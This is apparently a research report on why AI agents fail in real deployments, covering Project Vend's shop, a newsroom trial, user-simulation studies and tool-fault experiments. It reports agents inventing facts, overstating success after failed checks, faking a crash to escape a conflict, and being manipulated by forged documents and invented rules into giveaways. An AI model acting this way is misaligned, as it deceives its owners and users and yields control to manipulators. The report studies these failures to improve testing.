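Despite these results, agents with memory usually do better on average than agents without it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou ran three models on three simulated benchmarks, and stored runs raised success in all nine combinations, from an average of 40.6% to 53.5%. Stored rules also raised success in every combination, to an average of 49.0%. But some forms of memory lower success, and one rule-learning method cut the weakest model's success on household tasks from 29% to 7%.

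*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on DeepSeek V4 Flash with and without lessons from earlier runs. The agent did simulated household, science and crafting tasks, everyday tasks in apps, and retail customer service. It averaged 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone, and 90.2 when each lesson was linked to the run it came from and the agent could open that run to check. In one case, the agent relied on a lesson, written by another memory method, that a task was complete once an object lay beside a lit lamp. The run behind the lesson contradicted this, but the agent couldn't see that run, and it failed a task it could do without memory.

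Lee and colleagues also examined 355 failures with memory on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without it. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one. It traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed, and 20% of them to an item that was wrong. In the rest of that 52%, the agent misused a correct item, applied it outside its scope or overlooked a better one. The remaining 48% had no visible link to memory. When Lee and colleagues ran the agent again without memory, it failed in 9.7% of attempts on tasks that it had usually solved before, compared with 4.5% for the agent with linked lessons. A failure after a month of note-taking is therefore not by itself evidence against the notes, even if the agent did the same task correctly in its first week. To test a suspect note, an investigator would have to resume copies of the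 saved agent with and without it, as for any other feature.

Most of this evidence comes from tasks in which the agent learns at once whether it succeeded. Lee and colleagues labeled each stored run a success or failure, and Wang, Panaganti and Zhou recorded the outcome of each run. A shop agent that writes "customers accept a 40% markup" after one sale gets no such label, and the customers who walked away leave no record. Its lessons are likely to be worse than those in the experiments, and it is hard to predict from the experiments how much memory would help or harm the shop. Vending-Bench's memory test doesn't show this either, because it varied how much recent history the agents saw, not whether their notes were true. A more useful test would simulate a shop with delayed sales reports and compare three agents over the same months: one with its own notes, one with notes that a person corrects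 every week, and one that keeps only the supplier's and the bank's records.

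## How unscripted customers and coworkers push agents into bad decisions

Some of the false statements an agent receives come from the people it deals with. Real customers can come back the next day with a different argument, tell a colleague which argument worked, or ask for something no tester would have thought of, while a simulated user in a sandboxed test usually follows one script and is gone after the reset. Most of the documented cases come from Project Vend, Anthropic's shop, and they differ in how much pressure the agent needed before making a bad decision.

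### Discounts, onions and an election

Anthropic instructed the phase-one shopkeeper to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Customers on Slack still talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and it let many other people use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned its 25% staff discount, given that "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". The agent called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

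The agent may have forgotten the plan, if the announcement dropped out of the context window and was never saved to the notes. Or it may have agreed with whoever was talking to it, whether that was the critic or a customer who wanted a code. Someone with the log could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the announcement was in the model's input when it issued the next code.

Anthropic describes three more cases from phase two, when the shop had better tools and a chief-executive agent, Seymour Cash. In the first, a product engineer asked whether the shop would agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Both agents liked the idea, and Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop and the engineer settling any difference from the January price in cash. Another employee then pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts,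 and Cash cancelled the plan.

In the second case, an employee reported seeing people take things from the fridge without paying. The shopkeeper proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, though it had no way of knowing who they were. It then offered the employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour. When a colleague objected that the shopkeeper had no authority to hire anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage, it backed down and added that Cash would have had to approve the hire anyway.

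The third began with a vote on a name for the chief-executive agent. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it. The shopkeeper believed this and, after someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", announced that Mihir himself was now the elected chief executive.

Only the vote involved a false claim. Anthropic describes no pressure in the onion case beyond the engineer's question, and nobody had asked for a security job. A tester could reproduce the onion contract in a sandbox with a single message. The open setting mattered because someone there thought to ask about onions.

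Coworkers also stopped two of the three mistakes. The agents accepted the true objection about onions much as the shopkeeper had accepted the false claim about the vote, and Anthropic mentions no attempt to check either one. So coworkers can both correct and trick an agent that listens to everyone, and a tester who removes the people from the setting won't see either effect.

### Three weeks in a newsroom

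In mid-November 2025, Anthropic lent the shop to the *Wall Street Journal*. Joanna Stern's article about the run, republished by To Vima, describes a cabinet and a fridge without sensors or locks that Stern stocked herself. According to the Hebrew version, Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, the agent started with $1,000. At first a human had to approve its orders, but later it could make single purchases of up to $80 without approval.

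The newsroom first used the phase-one set-up, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The agent kept strictly to its rules while only a handful of people were in the Slack channel. Then the newsroom let in nearly 70 journalists. One exchanged more than 140 messages with the agent over several hours, pushing a false story about what it was, until it announced a giveaway that was supposed to last a day. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and every price dropped to zero. Around the same time, the agent approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

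A PlayStation 5 costs several times the $80 limit, so either a human approved the order or the limit had changed by then. If a human approved it, that person shares responsibility for part of the loss.

After about a week, the phase-two set-up took over, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Cash ended the giveaway, and for a while the shopkeeper rejected price cuts and special requests. Then the reporter behind the 140 messages returned with forged company documents in which a board suspended Cash's powers and all sales for profit. The shopkeeper told Cash, who discussed the news with it and accepted it, and everything was free again.

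Both set-ups failed, but it's unclear from the run whether the newer one was harder to fool. The phase-two agents faced journalists who already had a week's practice, which probably made their test harder.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent might have unravelled because its context window filled up and it lost track of its goals and rules. That could explain why it was strict in the early days, but the crowd grew along with the history, so the agent may have seemed strict only because few people were trying to fool it. To tell these explanations apart, a tester could give the forged documents to a fresh copy of the agent with only its instructions. If that copy accepts them, a full window was not necessary. Giving them to another copy with a long, harmless history would show whether length makes acceptance more likely. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that ran the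 experiment, also said that the model had fewer guardrails than the one ordinary Claude users get. The newsroom's results may therefore overstate how easily people could fool an agent built on the commercial product.

### Training to be helpful

Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems stem from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". The idea is plausible. In an ordinary chat, the person typing is also the person the model is supposed to serve. A shopkeeper talks to a customer but works for an owner who is absent from the conversation and wants a different price. A model trained on ordinary chats may treat the customer's request as its task and the owner's profit as secondary.

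Cash's habit of approving most requests for leniency fits this, since its job was to impose discipline. Other behaviour fits less well. Anthropic reports that the phase-one agent refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Poor business judgement also explains three of its mistakes better than kindness does. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. An agent eager to please would have bought the drinks, and so would one trying to make money. The agent also kept selling Coke Zero for $3 beside a fridge where staff could take the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out. And it quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost, a mistake that requires no persuasion from customers.

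Testers could learn more by changing who benefits from a concession. In a simulated shop, a customer would ask for a lower price in half of the runs, and a supplier would ask for a higher one in the other half, in wording as similar as possible. An agent that gives way equally often to both is agreeable to whoever is talking. If it gives way mainly to customers, that supports the helpfulness explanation, because customers most resemble the users in the model's training. To show that training caused the tendency, the developer would still have to run the same simulation on versions of the model from before and after the relevant training.

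### Repeated attempts

A simpler explanation is that people kept trying. Suppose an agent grants 2% of unreasonable requests. If the requests are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − 0.98^*n*, which is 87% for 100 requests. The table shows this chance for other rates.

| Chance of wrongly granting one request | 10 requests | 100 requests | 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
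| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

An agent that is ten times harder to fool can therefore withstand about ten times as many requests before it is equally likely to have failed. If an agent gives in to 2% of unreasonable requests, a sandboxed test with five of them would show no failure 90% of the time, and a benchmark that reports averages would correctly rate the agent 98% reliable. That rating would not reassure a shop owner much, because one successful request can lose the shop far more than one sale. In the newsroom, a single concession set every price to zero, and in phase one, a discount code obtained by one customer lowered the prices of others.

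A second check should help a great deal if it fails independently of the first. Two checks that each let through 2% of bad requests would together let through 0.04%, and the chance that at least one of 100 bad requests succeeds would fall to about 4%. Cash was not an independent check because it used the same model as the shopkeeper, so an argument that worked on one was likely to work on the other. A minimum price built into the checkout software would be a better second check because no argument from a customer could change it.

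Real requests aren't independent either. Customers learn which arguments work, so their chance of success rises over time. It may rise further if agents copy the patterns of behaviour in their past replies, as Arike and colleagues tentatively inferred from their simulated fund. In the newsroom's long conversation, if the reporter sent half of the 140 messages, one concession in 70 attempts is what a constant 1.4% chance per message would produce on average. But the early messages may have had no chance of working alone, and the last one may have worked only because of those before it.

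To tell whether an agent fails because of the number of attempts or because of earlier messages in the conversation, a tester can send it 100 unreasonable requests in one long conversation, then send one request to each of 100 fresh copies. If the agent gives way at about the same rate in both tests, the number of attempts explains the failure. If the rate climbs during the long conversation, the earlier messages contribute to the failure, and ending conversations sooner might help.

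The 2% is hypothetical, and the phase-one shopkeeper was probably much easier to persuade. Its actual rate is unknown because Anthropic's reports describe the discounts the agent granted but not how many people asked for one. Counting the requests would take little work, since they are all in the Slack channel.

### When people stopped pushing

Two changes in the field runs come close to an experiment on people, although nobody designed either of them as one.

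According to Anthropic, the Project Vend employees who tired of pressing for deals had largely moved on to other tricks, and later employees tested the agent less overall. Meanwhile the shop's results improved, and a chart described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* shows it making a steady weekly profit from October 2025. For the hypothetical agent that grants 2% of unreasonable requests, a fall from 100 such requests a week to 20 would cut the weekly chance of at least one succeeding from 87% to 33%, without any change in the agent. The new tools and procedures probably also explain some of the improvement.

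The giveaways came back when new people in the newsroom began pressing the agent. The earlier group had tired of pressing it, so the sequence resembles a test that removes a feature and then restores it. But the newsroom had its own budget and machine, and its journalists knew that Anthropic wanted them to find weaknesses. Customers of an ordinary shop would probably try less hard, but there would be more of them, over years instead of three weeks.

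The AI Village's organisers closed its chat to outsiders in 2025. Months later, four Claude models in the Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. According to AI Village, most of these contained errors or inventions, such as partnerships that did not exist. Tekofsky stresses that no human prompted this. The recipients didn't encourage the agents either. Only a few dozen emails reached anybody, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. AI Village reports that Heifer International was the only charity to answer the emails about the poverty project, and that both of its replies were rejections.

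Strangers in the chat therefore didn't cause these false claims. They may have contributed to earlier ones, but the Village has no count of false claims from a comparable task while the chat was open, and both the models and the goals had changed by the autumn. The closure is also weak evidence about discounts, because an agent can only give in to a request if somebody makes one. People still influenced the agents through the goal itself. An instruction to "reduce global poverty as much as you can" may lead a model to exaggerate what it has achieved.

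While the chat was open, people in it also helped the agents raise money for charity and gather 23 people for an event in a San Francisco park. Agents that ignored outsiders entirely would presumably have lost this help.

Agents can influence each other in similar ways. During a contest to play as many games as possible, the Village's agents announced which games they were beating, and others copied them. When the organisers repeated the contest without shared messages, the agents stuck with whichever game they had found first. This comparison isolates the effect of the messages better than the closure of the chat did, because the goal stayed the same. Here, copying coworkers raised the agents' scores.

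### Whether simulated users can stand in for people

Real people are slow and expensive, so testers rarely use them. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has the same design as the invented airline test, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. To pass, the agent must also include all the required information in its replies. The test measures whether an agent can get details from a customer over several turns, apply a policy and make the right changes. But each conversation starts from scratch, so the test leaves out customers who return after a refusal or have heard about a discount from a friend.

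*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reported that direct comparisons between simulated and real users were scarce. Two 2026 studies had people play the customer in τ-bench tasks.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 451 people the same instructions as 31 simulated users and compared how both groups talked to the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most of the users simulated by general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one.

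The simulated customers were politer than real people. GPT-4o used polite wording in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29%. Simulated users also tended to give more of the relevant details early and to push back less when something went wrong. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users create an "easy mode" for agents. Neither a stronger model nor better instructions reliably made simulated users more human. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one model's prompt to reflect their findings, some habits moved closer to people's, but overall similarity fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

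*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used fewer tasks and a wider range of people. Participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups, and each tried four of 18 retail tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o. The researchers chose the tasks by running each candidate five times with a simulated user and taking three from each level of success, from none out of five to five out of five, so the average success rate with simulated users is necessarily 50%.

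| Comparison | People | Tasks | Success with people | Success with simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 451, mostly English speakers in the US | 165, retail and airline | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |
| Seshadri and colleagues, all US participants | Six groups by dialect and age | 18, retail | 45.2% | 50% |
| Seshadri and colleagues, Standard American English | Three age groups | The same 18 | 50.6% | 50% |
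| Seshadri and colleagues, African American Vernacular English | Three age groups | The same 18 | 39.4% | 50% |

The near-perfect match in the third row hides large errors in both directions. When tasks are grouped by difficulty, agents' success rates with these speakers differed from their rates with simulated users by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Across all US participants, agents succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where their success rate with simulated users had been 0%, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had been 60%.

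Chance accounts for some of the first gap. A task that fails five times out of five probably failed partly through bad luck, and would do better on a second try with the same simulated user. Chance is a less likely explanation for the second gap, because runs with simulated users averaged about 68% on the full set of retail tasks, so a repeat would be expected to raise the score. But each level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could change the result a lot.

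For a shop, differences between groups of customers matter as much as the average. Agents did 11 points worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and the gap reached 19 points among participants aged 55 and over, though the older African American group had only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. Changing the model that played the customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 raised the same agent's score on all 115 retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. A tester who changes the simulated customer between two experiments could mistake the higher score for an improvement in the agent.

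The gap is also hard to interpret because the people in both studies were following assigned instructions. If a participant forgets to mention the second item to return, the database ends up in the wrong state and the agent fails, although with a real customer the omission would be the customer's own mistake. When Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind, they attributed 62% of the failures with people to the user, compared with 40% with simulated users. Zhou and colleagues found that participants judged 71% of the failed conversations successful. Agents may therefore appear to do better with simulated users partly because simulated users follow the script more closely, and τ-bench scores conversations against the script.

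Simulated users don't always follow their scripts, so an agent can be blamed when the customer asked for the wrong thing. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) checks for this by measuring whether the simulated user takes every prescribed step in order, and how far it gets before its first mistake. *VISTA* (2026) instead has annotators read only the customer's side of 300 conversations and judge whether a human or a bot wrote it. A quarter of the conversations came from real customers of an education service, who weren't playing a role. But a simulated user could pass that test and still be far more patient than a person who wants a refund.

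None of these comparisons includes people like those who caused the most trouble in Project Vend. Paid participants with a return to arrange had no reason to invent a company rule. Shapira and colleagues recruited people to attack agents and found that agents complied with strangers who were not their owners, but they did not compare these attackers with simulated ones. Evidence that simulated customers are too polite therefore only indirectly indicates how well they would imitate a determined haggler.

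Testers could fill this gap with a simulated shop that has no real goods. They would pay participants according to the discounts they obtain, give simulated users the same objective, and compare the share of requests the agent grants each group. If the rates are close, simulated users could make the hundreds of requests needed to find rare failures, and people could repeat a smaller sample, much as Zhou and colleagues recommend for ordinary tasks. Another group of paid participants would see which requests had worked for others, as customers in the newsroom could. Comparing the two paid groups would show how much of the agent's trouble came from customers learning from each other.

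## How platform faults and tool errors lead agents to invent facts or quit

When a website or app malfunctions, an agent often has to work out why from only a screenshot or a short error message, and a wrong guess can do as much damage as a customer's lie.

### Two weeks of misclicks

Tekofsky reports that during the AI Village's merchandise contest in the summer of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept clicking the wrong buttons. The agent blamed its computer. In its own account of the contest, published by AI Digest, it said that the drawing program XPaint opened whenever it tried to proceed, that its home directory became inaccessible, and that its terminal, browser and Gmail then all failed. On 9 July it posted "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help" on the publishing site Telegraph. In the post, which the sociologist Carrigan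 quotes in *Why we need a machine sociology #5*, the agent blamed a "fundamentally broken environment". According to AI Village, the organisers fixed the agent's computer and talked to it until its mood improved.

The one real fault, in its terminal, gave the agent some reason to suspect the computer the next time something odd happened.

The same agent got stuck again in December, when the organisers let each agent choose its own goal for a week. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), which Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised and which may contain errors, describes the agent's attempts to get a single web page from another agent. The first transfer delivered the wrong version, an email never arrived, Google Drive links refused the connection, and the computer lacked one of the usual download programs. DeepSeek-V3.2 sent the file as 23 blocks of encoded text, which also failed. After two and a half days,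 or about ten working hours, Gemini 3 Pro pasted the file into the chat in 24 pieces, and a checksum confirmed that the copy was exact.

This time Gemini 2.5 Pro kept trying until it succeeded, so it does not always give up. But the obstacles were different. A refused connection and a missing program produce explicit errors, which suggest trying another route, and other agents were there to help.

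Tekofsky contrasts Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, which persists through setbacks without expressing distress. But the newer model can still invent causes for faults. In that same December week, both models compiled detailed lists of supposed system bugs, and the organiser sent both a correction, which Gemini 2.5 Pro saved to its memory. During a chess tournament, Gemini 3 Pro seemed to believe that a human was operating its computer, had become slow and needed coffee.

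### Retry, report, invent or quit

An agent that meets a fault can try again, tell somebody, make up the missing result, or stop working on the task. The sensible choice depends on the fault. A timeout often clears by itself, so trying again can work. If each new attempt works half the time, three attempts will clear 87.5% of such faults. Trying again won't fix a missing permission, so the agent should look for another route or tell someone who can grant it.

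The categories can be hard to tell apart in a log. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a model-written profile, says the blocked agent posted nearly identical "I will wait" messages hundreds of times. Each message looks like a report, but an agent that does nothing else for hours has effectively quit.

A pass-or-fail test gives an agent the same zero whether it reports a fault, invents a result or quits, but the consequences for a shop owner would differ greatly. If the supplier's website is down, an honest report means the owner has to make a phone call, while an invented order number may lose the owner a customer. Agents sometimes make false claims even after an explicit error. In an assessment of coding agents in *AgentLens* (2026), 13 of 32 reviews found unverifiable or overstated checks, and some agents claimed success after a check had plainly failed.

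### How small error rates add up

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 steps without an error. This is a realistic length, because tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* took an average of 318 tool calls with Claude Opus 4.7.

The agent can make errors and still succeed if it repairs them. Its chance of finishing with no unrepaired errors rises to 22% if it repairs half of them and to 74% if it repairs nine in ten. Repair therefore matters as much as accuracy, but a ten-step test is a poor measure of it because there are usually no errors to repair.

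Agents seem to be poor at correcting errors. *SecondChance* (2026) has agents continue from a point where something needs correcting. In one of its studies, they made the correction in 260 of 1,728 scheduled runs, or 15%. An agent that corrected 15% of its errors would finish the 300-step job without a remaining error only 8% of the time. The benchmark's errors are probably harder to fix than a stray click, so this estimate is pessimistic.

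Gemini averaged 176 computer actions an hour over its time in the Village. At that rate, its two weeks, or ten working days of two or three hours, would contain roughly 3,500 to 5,300 actions, and even a 1% misclick rate would produce 35 to 53 unexpected screens. Its real misclick rate was probably much higher, and the errors were not independent, because an agent that misses a small button once tends to miss it again.

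### Why an unclear error invites a false explanation

When a click lands in the wrong place, the computer usually reports no error. It responds to whatever was clicked, for example by opening XPaint, and the next screenshot shows the result. But the model's history may record only that it clicked "Publish". A model relying on that text could reasonably infer that the computer is broken.

A hypothetical example shows how much this record matters. Suppose that 5% of clicks miss their target and the website misbehaves 0.5% of the time. An agent that knew both rates would attribute about 91% of unexpected screens to its own clicks. An agent that assumes its clicks are accurate will attribute all of them to the website.

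An agent can distinguish the two explanations by running a test whose result would differ between them, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely ran one. In June 2026, when it was blaming a hostile adversary, it took a firewall's list of blocked ports as evidence, although the list showed ordinary firewall behaviour. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), another model-written summary, describes how the other agents persuaded it to try a simple download and a simulated software installation. Both worked, and the agent retracted its theory that afternoon. The correction was still in its memory a week later, according to AI Village, but the agent was no better at its tasks and now blamed its failures on bugs.

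A tester could isolate the effect of unclear errors by changing the scaffold. On a fully working copy of the store website, one group of agents would get only the next screenshot after each click. A second group would also get a line naming the object the click hit. If the second group blamed the website less and gave up less often, the missing information was a cause. A third group could list products through a single function call instead of clicking, which would show whether the agent can do the job at all.

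### Rejected calls

The fault-injection studies make tools fail on purpose in a sandboxed test and compare the results with those from working tools.

In *AgentCE-Bench*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a partly filled schedule by querying a list of candidates, subject to rules about individual slots and the whole grid. In one experiment, the researchers rejected each tool call with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.3 to imitate network timeouts and service errors. Scores fell noticeably at 0.1 and further at 0.3, with the largest drops on longer and harder schedules.

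Lost steps probably don't explain the drop. An agent that repeats every rejected call needs 1/(1 − *p*) times as many calls, which is 11% more at *p* = 0.1 and 43% more at *p* = 0.3. The model in this experiment, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 156 steps per task in the main benchmark, and the limit was 600, so most tasks left plenty of room to retry. But agents can also make only a limited number of some queries, and if rejected calls count toward those limits, even an agent that always retried would do worse.

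The experiment covers one model in one of the benchmark's six domains. It shows that unreliable tools can lower scores when everything else is held fixed. But Yang and colleagues report only the scores, which don't distinguish agents that gave up from agents that filled a slot with a guess.

### Truncated data and locked doors

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, did separate these responses. They built 30 multi-step tasks on a real file system, real databases and a local web server, and made a chosen tool call fail in one of nine ways. Some faults were permanent, and others cleared on half of the retries. Every task had another route to the answer. Four agents produced 2,100 runs with a scheduled fault, and a separate model compared each final answer with the known correct one.

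Overall, the agents answered correctly in 46% of these runs, gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 17%, and admitted failure or gave no answer in 37%. The results for six of the nine faults follow.

| Fault | Correct | Invented or wrong answer | Admitted failure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cut short | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Data corrupted | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Timeout | 60% | 15% | 25% |
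| Login required | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| Permission denied | 7% | 15% | 78% |
| Database locked | 55% | 6% | 39% |

Truncated data misled agents far more than any error message did. In one run, a tool call appeared to succeed but returned only half of the rows. The agent added them up and reported revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750.

To test whether the content of a tool's response caused false answers, Kaynar and colleagues varied only what the tool returned, keeping the tool, the moment of failure and the persistence of the fault the same. Agents gave a false answer in 35% of runs after a misleading partial result, 20% after a valid but empty one, and 16% after a clear denial. The gap varied by model, at 25% against 0% for DeepSeek-V4, a reasoning model, and 37% against 33% for the small Llama-3.1-8B.

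Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, but this depends largely on one fault, truncated data. The other eight faults led to false answers at rates between 6% and 16%, a narrower range than the 5.5% to 26% across the four models. Part of the 26% for Llama-3.1-8B may not be caused by faults, since a weak model can give a wrong answer even when every tool works, and the main tables cover only runs with a scheduled fault. Models with similar success rates can also differ in how often they give false answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4 (63% against 68%) but gave false answers more than three times as often.

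Runs that retried a visibly failing call three or more times ended in a false answer 7% of the time, compared with 21% for runs with one retry or none. Retrying may not explain the difference. Truncated data never fails visibly, so all the runs with truncated data fall into the low-retry group and raise its rate. Agents seldom questioned data that arrived without an error. In 91% of the runs with truncated or corrupted data, they repeated the call at most once.

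Three changes to the agents help explain the false answers. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the model's reasoning step before it acts, false answers rose from 17% to 26%, while correct answers stayed the same. An instruction never to invent a value lowered false answers to 14% overall but didn't reduce them when data was truncated, since the agent had no sign that anything was missing. Adding a stronger model to monitor the run, and code to check whether the numbers in an answer appeared in any tool output, cut false answers to 11%. These checks also helped least with truncated data, because a total computed from half the rows is consistent with what the tool returned.

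Open platforms often return partial data, such as the first page of search results or a mailbox that hasn't finished loading. A sandboxed test with working copies of everything never does this unless somebody builds it in. The study's last column combines agents that reported the problem with agents that produced nothing. Its runs also ended after 20 steps, so it can't show an agent becoming discouraged over two weeks. The closest laboratory equivalent is Vending-Bench, where misreading a single delivery date could lead an agent to close its business.

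### Errors that arrive as data

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies faults that reach the model in an agent system that runs every day. The system is Wu's own personal assistant, built around OpenClaw, with about 40 scheduled jobs. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic check passed. Wu classifies four of them as cases where the system turned polluted input into confident false output.

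In the most striking one, a nightly job summarised the user's notes in search of connections between them. A malformed character in a scraped page cut a request short, and the server answered with an error. A logging function then wrote the error message to the channel that the next program read as data. The model therefore received a list of strings like "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" where it expected excerpts from notes, with instructions to find patterns. It wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent this to the user as a routine digest. (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models.)

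The scaffold, not an outside platform, was at fault here. It mislabelled an error as data, and the model did roughly what its instructions asked. Wu made several repairs but credits most of the effect to sending log messages to a separate channel. A replay could check this by giving the same model the same error strings, once among the notes and once in a field marked as an error.

The other three incidents fit Wu's description less well. In one, an old system alert remained in the chat history, and the model answered an unrelated question with instructions to change the computer's security settings. In another, nothing had failed beforehand, but the model had a list of recent papers and announced a software release that had never happened. In the last, a fallback script, rather than a model, invented text that looked like a weekly review and recorded success. So only two of the 22 incidents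 show a model turning an error or alert into a false story.

Wu's most transferable observation may be that an empty result can mean access was denied. A backup failed for 60 days because the operating system had denied it access to a disk. The diagnostic tools ran under the same restriction and returned nothing, which was recorded as normal. An agent that searches a mailbox without permission and gets an empty list faces the same problem, since it can't tell "no messages" from "no access".

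Wu estimates that a person reading the output caught about 70% of these failures and that unit tests caught almost none. The unit test figure follows from how the failures were selected, because a failure caught by a test would not have counted as silent. Wu and an AI collaborator ran the system, wrote the reports and assigned the categories, without independent coders. The study is good evidence that these failures occur in ordinary use, but weak evidence of how often they occur.

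### When every honest answer is off limits

An agent may also invent a fault. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, began with a test of a banking agent on GPT-4o. The agent had to verify a customer's identity before giving out billing information, and it resisted two attempts to override this rule. The user then threatened that "the LLM connection will die". The agent's next three replies were Python error messages with memory addresses. When the user offered to complete the verification, the agent carried on as normal. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that it faked a crash.

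The errors may have been real. They closely resemble the message that Tenacity, a common Python library for retrying failed calls, produces when it gives up. Rodríguez and colleagues mention that a content filter on the model provider's platform blocked some of their later prompts as jailbreak attempts, and the user in this conversation had just made two such attempts. A blocked call could have made the scaffold produce this kind of message. But the printed addresses contain the letter *w*, which never occurs in a hexadecimal number, and Rodríguez and colleagues state that no such exceptions existed in the system. The model's raw output would show whether it invented the errors, but they have not released the source code or the data. The fake crash did not recur in their controlled experiments.

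In those experiments, fixed rules kept the agent from giving a customer the requested information, while a second model played the customer, who grew increasingly frustrated. Across nine levels, the instructions ruled out more and more honest responses, such as admitting to being an AI or citing a policy. At the four lowest levels, the agent invented no technical excuses in 360 turns. At level 5, it had no billing data and could not drop its role, and its instructions mentioned only a screen that was still loading. It invented a delayed "hand-off" between two systems and told the customer about it. It invented such excuses in six of eight longer sessions at levels 5 and 7.

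Rodríguez and colleagues call this behaviour spontaneous, which is questionable because the instructions may have encouraged it. Each level adds to the instructions. Level 2 gave the agent permission to offer plausible explanations, level 3 hinted at strategies of this kind, and level 7 supplied examples. The permission and hints had no visible effect while the agent had an honest way out, but they may have contributed once it had none. The failure may therefore need both the prompting and the lack of an honest way out. The study did not include a version that removes the honest ways out without giving any hints, which would help test this.

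When Rodríguez and colleagues gave the agent the correct balance partway through a conversation, it used the figure only if it had not yet invented anything, and ignored it once it had made two or more false claims. This evidence is also limited, because there were six trials with one run each, and two were at level 7, where the instructions forbade the agent to take back earlier statements.

The evidence therefore covers one older model under extreme instructions. Milder versions of the conflict occur in real deployments when a company tells its agent to stay in character, keep internal details private and always be helpful, and then the database goes down. The app-building agent faced a similar conflict when a form required a phone number. An owner can test for this conflict by disconnecting the database in a sandboxed copy and checking whether the agent has any permitted way to say that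 it doesn't know.

### An invented account without a fault

In the first phase of Project Vend, the agent running the shop told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that did not exist. Anthropic reported no outage, failed lookup or error message beforehand. Its report is short, so an unreported fault is possible, but the simpler explanation is that a customer needed an account name, the agent didn't have the right one in its context window, and it made up a plausible one.

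The missing fact resembles the empty result in the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, except that the agent may never have called a tool. If so, nothing in the scaffold would have signalled a problem. An agent can therefore invent a fact like this without a platform fault, and repairing every platform in the shop might not have prevented it.

A tester could ask copies of the agent where to send a payment under three conditions: with the real account name in the instructions, without it, and without it but with a tool that can look it up. If the agent invents a name only in the second condition, one line of instructions or one tool would prevent the failure. If it ignores the tool in the third, the model's habit of answering from memory is part of the cause, and a better safeguard would be code that compares any account name in an outgoing message with the one on file, much as Kaynar and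 colleagues checked numbers against tool outputs.

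## Whether real money changes what an agent does

Project Vend's AI shopkeeper put real payments at risk when it told customers to pay a Venmo account that did not exist. But the model receives a bank balance, like everything else in an open setting, only as text, and a simulator can give it the same text.

Real money can therefore affect an agent only indirectly. The agent may believe its actions have real consequences. Customers and suppliers can profit from its mistakes, so they have a reason to look for them. Losses last because nobody can reset a bank account. Every run also puts money at risk, so testers make few runs and may miss rare failures.

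### Cubes below cost and a $100 drink

In phase one, the shop's net value fell most steeply when the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. The money left the account when the agent bought the cubes, but its mistake was to quote prices without researching them, for items that, according to Anthropic, could have carried a high margin.

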